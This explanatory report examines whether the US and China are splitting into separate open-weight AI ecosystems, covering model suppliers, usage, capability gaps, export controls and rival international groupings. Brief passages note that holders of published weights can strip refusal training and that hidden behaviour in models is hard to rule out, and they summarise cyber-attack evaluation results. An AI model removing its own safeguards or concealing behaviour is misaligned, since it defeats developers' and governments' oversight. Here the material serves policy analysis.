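# Whether a US-China split in open-weight AI can be avoided, and what it would cost AI safety research

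## Open-weight models and the countries that supply them

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI models. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations 35, while no other country released more than eight, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the National Law Review. The best American models are mostly closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service or an approved host. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means the developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, run and modify.

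For now, users freely mix American and Chinese models. Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on a Chinese model. But both governments now restrict, or propose to restrict, what can pass between the two countries. Restrictions that go far enough would cause a split, meaning a lasting division in which each country and its partners use separate models, tools and research channels.

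### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model has learned. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly to improve the model's output. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. They can also change its behaviour by training it a little further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

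People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. In software, open source means that anyone can read the code and see how the product works. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full training code, so users cannot rebuild the model from scratch. DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 all come without their training data (KrASIA, August 2026, from Nikkei Asia), so users can run and alter them but cannot inspect what they were trained on.

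After releasing a closed model, its developer can monitor for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these controls when they publish a model's weights. Copies spread to private machines that nobody monitors, and people who hold the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

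Governments face the same limit. The US Commerce Department could cut off foreign access to two closed Anthropic models in June 2026 with a letter to the company, but a letter to the developer would not cut off access to an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

This matters to AI safety research, the technical work on making AI systems behave as intended, finding out what they can do, and preventing serious harm from them. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities, some design safeguards, and some study the computations inside a model. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders remove its safeguards, but it also makes some kinds of this research possible.

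### Who supplies them

Four Chinese families of models come up most often:

- **DeepSeek**, a startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. Its current flagship is V4 Pro.
- **Qwen** comes from Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, and ranges from models small enough for modest hardware to very large ones. NDTV reports that Alibaba plans to publish the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.
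- **Kimi** is the work of Moonshot AI, a startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent.
- **GLM** comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 and which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

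The United States also has suppliers, including Google DeepMind with Gemma, OpenAI with gpt-oss, Nvidia with Nemotron, and Meta. Meta's Llama models were once the industry standard, and it released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. But on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers, Meinhardt and colleagues found 22 Chinese releases above the best American open-weight model in December 2025. Europe's only contender, the French company Mistral, had one model in the top 25. National projects elsewhere often start from another developer's weights. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its flagship regional model to a Qwen base.

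The Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its stronger models closed, so the divide between open and closed models does not exactly follow national lines. A table published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service.

### How widely people use them

Nobody knows exactly how widely open-weight models are used, because people can run them on their own hardware without telling anyone. The available figures come from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download models, and OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers access hundreds of competing models.

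Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Meinhardt and colleagues cite *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, for these shares. They also report that Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family in September 2025, based on Hugging Face data that the ATOM Project compiled. The figures for 2026 are larger but less reliable. The National Law Review reports more than one billion downloads for Qwen. Alibaba claims more than three billion for all of its roughly 460 open models, but this is a wider category, and the company did the count itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

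Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds a year. Download counts don't measure capability either, because running costs and ease of deployment also seem to drive what users choose, as Meinhardt and colleagues observe.

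Derivative models, the fine-tuned versions that developers publish, show which models people build on. Chinese models were the base for 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to the ATOM Project's compilation. The National Law Review puts Qwen alone at roughly 40% in mid-2026 but doesn't show how that share was calculated. Both figures leave out versions that companies keep private, and both count a hobbyist's abandoned experiment the same as any other model.

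Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly traffic in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The National Law Review puts all Chinese models' share at about 61% of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Both figures are second-hand. In August, OpenRouter's own ranking gave DeepSeek 27%, and KrASIA's article concluded from this that it was the most-used AI model in the world. The ranking does not show that, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, often on price, and its counts leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, which attract bulk work. A long test run that cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek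 V4 Pro at list prices.

Separate indicators agree that, among open-weight models, developers now prefer Chinese ones, so this conclusion is fairly secure. No one knows how much of the world's AI use this represents.

### How far behind the best closed models they are

Evaluators usually measure the gap in months, counting the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI run their own tests, some of them private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives its results for GLM, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's earlier result for DeepSeek. The Council on Foreign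 Relations (CFR) quotes DeepSeek's own estimate from the company's technical paper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes the most recent finding.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | General | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
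| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available on each day from January to May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, concluded that public tests understate the gap by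 almost a factor of two. Some public tests have also become too easy to distinguish between models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, every model in CAISI's comparison scored 97% or more.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as "matching" a closed model. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark data many times and treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous standard. If the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher, the estimated lag from the same data is six months instead of four.

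Test conditions bias comparisons between closed and Chinese models in both directions. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so its comparison includes capabilities the public cannot use. Outside evaluators often run Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep their test questions private, and a faulty host makes a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators also cannot score models that laboratories have not let them test.

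Six to eight months looks like a better estimate of the gap in general ability than Epoch AI's four, since Epoch AI expects its method to understate the gap. The trend is less clear, because UK AISI's cyber gap narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general gap widened slightly, from three months to four.

Measuring the gap between models in months also hides what the weaker model cannot do. Lambert (2026) makes this complaint about single-number comparisons in general in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But in a separate test on 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its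 own choosing on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### Why Chinese companies publish and most American leaders do not

Chinese developers give weights away in the hope of selling something else. Alibaba wants companies that adopt Qwen to rent its cloud. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, so they work with other providers and install models for clients. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how much money this will make, and Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Publishing weights also earns researchers a reputation abroad, and it lets foreign customers run the models on their own machines without sending data to China. Once several rivals had published strong models, it became difficult for other developers to keep theirs closed. Baidu, whose chief executive had championed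 closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

Smaller budgets and American controls on advanced chips have limited Chinese laboratories' computing power and pushed them towards models that are cheap to run, as Chan told Congress, and such models suit users who host their own. The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since its national plan of 2017 and presents it to poorer countries as an alternative to American restrictions. Still, DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little direct state support, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a serious accident or security scare could turn the government against open release.

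The leading American companies have less financial reason to publish their weights. Their strongest models earn subscriptions and usage fees directly, and publishing the weights would let any hosting company sell the same product without having paid to train it. The biggest American technology groups can also afford to compete on scale. Chan put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, against Alibaba's $53 billion for AI over three years. The American companies that do publish weights also have commercial reasons. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, and people who run free models have a reason to buy more of them.

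### What American export law can reach

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign persons or countries. The US Commerce Department applies them to advanced AI chips, and it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. The National Law Review noted that, as of July 2026, a rule on the weights of advanced closed models remained in the federal code, although the department had stopped enforcing it.

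The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which suppliers cannot send controlled items without a licence. Both instruments govern what leaves the United States or reaches a foreign party. They may still apply to how an American company works with a Chinese developer, but neither by itself forbids an American to download a Chinese model. Banning such downloads would require a different kind of law.

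## What would turn the competition into a Cold War

The rivalry turns into a Cold War when the two governments work to bring about a lasting split and press other countries to take a side. In a split, models, tools and research channels all separate, in partner countries too, and stay separate. A law against downloading Chinese models would bring a split closer but would not be enough by itself. The US letter that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 was not enough either, because the restriction ended after a review, as Gardels notes in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*.

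### What does not count as a split

Ordinary commercial competition can drive one country's models out of a market without causing a split. If every American company dropped Qwen because an American model had become cheaper, they could go back to it the following year. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models abroad doesn't show that blocs are forming either, as long as users choose them for price and quality and remain free to switch.

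Trade decoupling, a deliberate reduction in trade between the two countries, is also something different. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and China's retaliation by May 2025 included bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. But Chinese models spread abroad during the same years. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* attributes some of this to open weights, which can be sent abroad without an export licence. So trade in hardware can shrink while the exchange of models grows.

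Restrictions based on nationality are hardest to distinguish from controls on a dangerous capability. A government could require a licence for any model that can carry out most of a simulated attack on a company network, whoever built it. The best American models got much further than Kimi K3 in the simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI ran, so this rule would apply to American developers first. A government could also set a stricter limit for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them. That would mostly affect Chinese companies, but Meta and Nvidia would face the same limit. One way to check whether a restriction depends on nationality is to ask whether it would still apply if a French company published the same model with the same test results.

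A weakness of that check is that nationality can be a proxy for a property that is hard to test. For example, outsiders cannot easily rule out hidden behaviour in a model without its training data. A government may also reasonably not want a rival state's companies supplying its armed forces, regardless of test results. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues against a general ban on Chinese open models but accepts that the US government can decline to buy particular products for its own use. Limiting what soldiers and civil servants use isn't a split, because everyone else remains free to choose.

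Controls can also shift from guarding against misuse in general to targeting one country. According to the Cairo Review essay, whose author strongly opposes the US chip controls, early advocates of those controls worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general and only later focused on China.

### Five signs

Someone who wanted to know whether a split was under way could watch for five things.

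1. Governments bar models in both directions, so that Chinese users cannot get American models and American users cannot get Chinese ones. US policymakers have considered measures that would effectively ban Chinese open models, according to Schnapper-Casteras. Beijing has discussed limiting foreign access to its leading models, according to a Reuters report that RTVI's *«Нельзя усидеть на двух стульях»* summarises in Russian. So far these are discussions.
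2. Governments make third countries choose. Persuasion and competing offers are normal diplomacy. The sign is a condition, such as losing access to chips or to a partnership unless a country gives up the other side's models or organisations.
3. Researchers lose contact with each other. A fall in joint papers could have innocent causes, so the evidence should include a rule that forbids contact or researchers who say they avoid it out of fear. Studies in a literature review, He and Heeks' *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, describe both: strict research-security rules in the two countries, and Chinese-American scientists who considered leaving the United States during an FBI campaign called the China Initiative.
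4. Governments justify restrictions by a model's nationality instead of its properties.
5. Each restriction becomes the official reason for the next. Two governments can tighten their rules in the same month for unrelated reasons, so the order of events proves little without the reasons they give.

A split would consist of blocked models, forced choices and isolated researchers. The other two signs, restrictions based on nationality and restrictions imposed in response to the other side's, would make it hard to reverse. A developer can strengthen a model's safeguards or submit it to more tests, but neither would address a restriction based on the developer's nationality. Restrictions imposed in response to the other side's will tend to stay until one government is willing to move first. This is a version of what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one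 state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

### Models that belong to more than one country

In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it described as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a programme through which Japan's economy ministry and a government technology agency promote domestic AI, paid part of the development cost (Rakuten, 2026). Rakuten credited "the open-source community" without naming a base model. Japanese users opened the configuration file and found that the model was DeepSeek V3. Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's licence notice and added it only after users pointed this out, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, which relays Chinese media. Some users were already suspicious because the model described China's claim to a group of disputed islands alongside Japan's.

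This case counts against a split. Rakuten, a company in a country allied with the United States, used Japanese public money to adapt a Chinese model, and no government stopped it. GENIAC also funded a model that Abeja built on Qwen. One complaint was that Rakuten had left out the licence notice, which was misconduct that would have been just as wrong with an American model. The other complaint, that taxpayers had paid for a Chinese download, was about nationality. If Japan had responded by excluding Chinese base models from GENIAC regardless of their test results, that would have been the fourth sign.

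Singapore and Japan were both among the seven founders of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains that began in December 2025, yet Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model is built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Pax Silica mainly concerns physical supplies such as chips and critical minerals, so its members can still choose Chinese weights. If Washington added a condition ruling out Chinese models, Singapore would have to rebuild Sea-Lion on somebody else's weights, because it has no frontier laboratory of its own.

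Schnapper-Casteras asks how a US ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version that someone later hosts in Europe. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor has already done the first, building its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a legal information page. Under a nationality rule, officials would first have to decide how much modification turns a Chinese model into an American one, whereas a capability rule would let them decide by testing the finished product.

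A ban on Chinese models has to define which derivatives count as Chinese, and neither of the obvious definitions works well. If every descendant of a Chinese model counts, the ban covers Rakuten's model, Sea-Lion and a large share of the derivative models on Hugging Face. If a little further training is enough to make a model exempt, anyone can evade the ban quickly. A government trying to close this gap would have to press its allies to trace and exclude Chinese weights too, which would produce the second sign. A domestic ban could therefore push towards a split even if the government only wanted to make it effective.

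### The World AI Cooperation Organization and its American counterpart

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there. China's premier had proposed it a year earlier. Its stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, Serbia, Indonesia and ten African countries. Brunei, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and others signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and by mid-August there were 38 signatories. In November China became the first signatory to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation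 Agreement* (2026).

WAICO, which China leads and the United States stays out of, is a bloc only if joining it means giving something up. JNS's *Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?*, an opinion piece, treats WAICO's members and Pax Silica's as two opposing camps. But WAICO's published aims concern cooperation and help for poorer countries, and Kazakhstan became a founding member three weeks after joining Pax Silica. Most of WAICO's likely uses, such as training places and shared projects, would leave members free to buy from anyone.

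WAICO could still be used to bring about a split. An institution that can spread a resource can also ration it, according to an article in Homeland Security Newswire. If Beijing limited foreign access to its best models and gave WAICO members priority, the models a country could get would start to depend on its membership. China's planning ministry has already tied the sharing of open-source models to compliance systems, and the country's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse them.

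The clearest move towards a forced choice is a letter the State Department drafted to the 35 countries and regions that signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, citing Reuters, reports that the draft warns that taking part in Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft doesn't name China or WAICO. It was undated and unsent when Reuters described it in August, and The Times of Central Asia notes that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. So far, the draft shows only that officials have considered forcing a choice. The second sign will be present if the department sends the letter and penalises a country that ignores it.

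Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, would come under pressure first. It has long sought practical relations with rival powers rather than alignment with one. Southeast Asia has more at stake. Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei have signed up to WAICO. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, says in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that both powers now press the region much more openly. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) nevertheless concludes that Southeast Asian countries can draw on both to a surprising degree. It names Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as countries that have ties to both powers but have stayed out of Pax Silica.

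### How well the comparison with the US-Soviet Cold War fits

The Cold War comparison partly fits. The two largest powers disagree about how to govern, build coalitions and compete for influence in poorer countries. Both regard AI as important to their armed forces. Officials also risk repeating a Cold War mistake. One study that He and Heeks quote cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when Washington made policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

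Sharing open weights has a precedent in the early years of the nuclear arms race, when the United States and the Soviet Union also shared and exported nuclear technology to win friends and seal alliances. A columnist in the Indian newspaper DT Next used this history in 2026 to explain current policy, writing that Washington treats the most advanced models like nuclear weapons, while Beijing shares its companies' models as if they were nuclear energy. The columnist had long suspected that China was open only because it was behind, but became a little more confident that it was sincere when Moonshot decided to publish Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier.

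The parallel explains why a government might give away something valuable, but open weights differ from reactors in two ways. A reactor's supplier has a lasting hold over the importing country, which goes on needing fuel, parts and engineers, whereas a developer that has released a model's weights can withhold only the next version. The same weights can also either answer customers' questions or help attack a network, while a power station is not itself a bomb.

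The most obvious difference from the US-Soviet rivalry is trade. The American and Chinese technology industries depend on each other for customers, chips and minerals. The Cairo Review's essay estimates the cost of disruption from chip controls at hundreds of billions of dollars, though that figure comes from an opponent of the controls. Trade makes a split more expensive, but it also gives each government more things to cut off, so it does not guarantee restraint.

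Private companies build the models, and their interests cross national borders. In July 2026, as Washington debated restrictions, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others published a letter defending open-weight models. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed another, citing a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Soviet technology had no comparable group of American businesses defending it. The companies' independence from their governments is less certain. The Cairo Review's essay says China's leading developers have little or no connection with its military, while other writers whom He and Heeks review point to China's policy of fusing civil and military technology. The Pentagon has awarded multibillion-dollar contracts to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

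Because model weights can be copied, a ban in 2027 would not remove Qwen or DeepSeek models from the computers that already hold them. It would make new releases harder to obtain and deter law-abiding companies and universities from openly using the old ones, but it would have much less effect on anyone willing to break the law.

There are also more capable third countries than there were in the 1950s. He and Heeks cite 2021 figures in which the European Union matched China in AI-related company patents, and the rest of the world combined exceeded both. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that advanced chip factories need. South Korea's presidential adviser on AI wants a "sovereign" national system and has promoted the idea to countries wary of both powers. But no third country releases nearly as many notable models as the United States or China. Third countries can adapt models, supply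 the chip industry and refuse to take sides, but few could replace both suppliers.

American pressure may also push other governments in a direction Washington does not want. Gardels reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said the cut-off of Fable 5 had made many governments more anxious to secure their own supply of AI. Ng said some of them turned to open weights because nobody can take away a model they already hold.

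### Whether the phrase helps to cause what it describes

The term "AI cold war" dates to an October 2018 article in *Wired* magazine, according to He and Heeks, who reviewed 62 academic publications that discuss it. They distinguish it from milder terms such as "AI competition". People who speak of a cold war present the other country as a security threat that calls for exceptional measures, and describe the relationship in military terms.

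Critics argue that describing Chinese AI as a threat can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It helps American officials win support for controls and military spending. Chinese leaders treat those measures as proof of hostility and use them to mobilise local governments, companies and the public behind national AI. American officials then cite the Chinese effort as confirmation of the threat. The Cairo Review's essay makes the same argument about the belief that whichever country builds human-level AI first will dominate the other.

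Some critics add that American technology companies can use the phrase to resist regulation and attract public money. That fits part of the industry. An OpenAI executive recently warned of "full AI communism" in the debate over open models, according to Schnapper-Casteras, and OpenAI's business depends mostly on closed models. But Nvidia and Microsoft took the other side in the same month, so the industry has no single interest in a cold war. Another criticism, that the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, is weaker now. One study in the review counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, but China had closed much of that gap by 2025.

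The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. AI has military uses, both armed forces are investing in it, and neither government can be sure what the other will do with it. Realist scholars expect a rising power and an established one to compete anyway. A few of the publications in the review criticise the phrase but accept that it rests partly on "genuine security concerns and important unknowns". China officially rejects the term and accuses the US of a "cold war mentality", but it has built up military AI too.

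The reply is better supported on whether a rivalry exists. He and Heeks's review of arguments about the phrase cannot show that the phrase caused a particular control or budget. The critics have a stronger case about the form the rivalry takes. Officials who think in terms of two camps have a ready reason to restrict a model for being Chinese or American, and less reason to ask what it can do. That would make the fourth sign more likely even if both governments' fears were well founded.

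## How American and Chinese restrictions have followed one another

The measures since 2022 only partly fit the pattern of a spiral, in which each government restricts AI because the other has just done so. Beijing has openly retaliated against American restrictions on drones and telecoms equipment, but it gives other reasons for its proposed controls on AI models. Washington has mostly reacted to what Chinese companies can build and to the ways they get around earlier American rules.

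| Date | Measure | Binding? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, expanded 2023 and 2024 | US controls on advanced chips | Yes | China's access to advanced computing |
| 2025 | US drafts against Chinese open models | No | No published rule |
| June 2026 | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, eased within three weeks | National security, against all foreign users |
| Summer 2026 | Chinese meetings on limiting foreign access to models | No | None published |
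| From July 2026 | Reported US plans for a gradual ban on Chinese open models | No | No published rule |
| 16 October 2026 | Chinese registration of technology exports | Yes | To monitor exports and prevent risks |
| 16 October 2026 | Chinese draft export catalogue | No | Misuse and loss of control, "not aimed at any country" |
| 19 November 2026 | US remote-computing rule | Yes | Chinese companies' use of US chips abroad |

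### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology. It wanted to limit China's ability to obtain high-end chips, build supercomputers and make advanced semiconductors, as Shivam (2026) recounts in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. On 17 October 2023 the department changed the technical thresholds and added measures against evasion, and on 2 December 2024 it revised the rules again. These controls are binding and China is their main target. The department imposed them because it was worried about what China could do with the chips, not in response to a Chinese restriction on AI.

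An earlier dispute, over the video app TikTok, is a better example of the spiral. In 2020 Washington threatened to ban the app unless a US buyer acquired its American business. Beijing then added algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

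American chip policy has also loosened at times, so restrictions have not simply escalated. In April 2025 Commerce sent Nvidia a private letter requiring a licence to sell its H20 chip to China "for the indefinite future", and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed in July. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case. The National Law Review lists nine conditions, including a cap tied to Nvidia's shipments within the United States and a requirement that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them.

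### Whether the controls changed what developers did

Private developers may have reacted to the chip controls even where Beijing did not. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a reaction by counting forks on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in their own account, usually to use or modify it.

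The study covers the American chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which mainly subsidised chipmaking in the United States. For each of these four events, Jin and colleagues counted the weekly forks of each project from five weeks before to five weeks after, and compared every week with the week just before the event.

Around these events, projects related to large language models gained an average of 0.143 weekly forks each in activity the study associates with China and 0.012 in activity it associates with the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. It was largest around the export controls, as one would expect if chip shortages were pushing Chinese developers towards models they could run and adapt themselves.

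Chinese programmers might simply have been busier in those weeks, so the study also makes a comparison that allows for this:

(change in Chinese forks of language-model projects − change in American forks of the same projects) − (change in Chinese forks of other projects − change in American forks of the same projects)

If programmers in one country were forking more of everything, the second bracket would cancel most of the effect.

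Jin and colleagues claim only that the policy events and the forks are associated. A stronger claim would be hard to support, mainly because they did not know where the programmers were. They assigned a fork to China if it happened at or before hour 17 of the day, and to the United States if it happened later. If they used Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's public records do, their "Chinese" activity includes the European and Indian working days and mornings on the American east coast. The Chinese period also covers 18 hours of the day, while the American period covers six. If forks were spread evenly over the day, that difference alone would make a worldwide rise look three times larger in the Chinese series. The measured rise was about twelve times larger, so the uneven hours probably don't explain all of it.

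Other events fell within the same windows. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the December controls, and a popular new model attracts forks regardless of US policy. In 2022, the week before the October controls was China's National Day holiday, when many Chinese programmers were away from work, so using it as the baseline makes the following weeks look busier. The comparison with other projects should remove a holiday effect that is the same for all kinds of projects, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 were calculated before that subtraction. The first two windows also overlap by more than a week, so some days count as both after the CHIPS Act and before the October controls.

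The same study found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted relative to American research towards making models cheaper to run. This shift is easier to connect to a chip shortage, although researchers everywhere had reasons to want cheaper models.

Even if the controls caused the extra forks, this would be weak evidence for a spiral of restrictions. The study counts forks of language-model projects from any country, so the result would mean that American restrictions made Chinese developers more interested in open models, including American ones. China had also been promoting open collaboration since its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, long before the chip controls.

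### From Anthropic's models to Chinese ones

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The order came in an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about military-intelligence users. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with extra safeguards, but the National Law Review reported later that month that only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5.

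The department cited national security, according to the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Boston 25 News). Its order applied equally to a bank in Paris and a laboratory in Beijing, so it was not aimed only at China and was not an obvious response to anything China had done. It showed other governments that Washington could cut off an American model overnight. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that this power would damage American AI companies as well as their foreign customers.

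Within weeks, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a commentary by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster, reviews that report. The ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' three sources said participants discussed both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

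The only evidence that these meetings were a reply to the June order is their timing. Webster suggests that officials might worry about security risks from open weights or about China's competitiveness. The meetings seem to have come before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, because Webster described Shanghai's July AI conference as still to come and named Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the top open model by some measures. So the ministry was probably not reacting to any American alarm about Kimi K3.

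Kimi K3 made Chinese open models a more pressing issue in Washington. It was the first Chinese model to beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot had promised to publish its weights. Reports then emerged that the US was planning a gradual ban on Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had already drafted measures against such models in 2025, and the administration had held off adding DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to the Entity List. None of this created a binding rule against downloading a Chinese model. If officials were responding to Kimi K3, they were responding to a Chinese company's plan to release a model openly, which is hard to describe as a Chinese restriction.

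The United States may since have sanctioned some Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's Commerce Ministry complained of such sanctions on 1 December, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730 (2026), which does not name the start-ups or investors.

### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. Those six include software that uses AI to write and disguise malicious code, and AI agents for highly sensitive settings such as national defence.

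For most open-weight developers, the important item is a licence requirement for the "core technology" of large models. This covers weights, key checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
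- it ranks in the global top ten.

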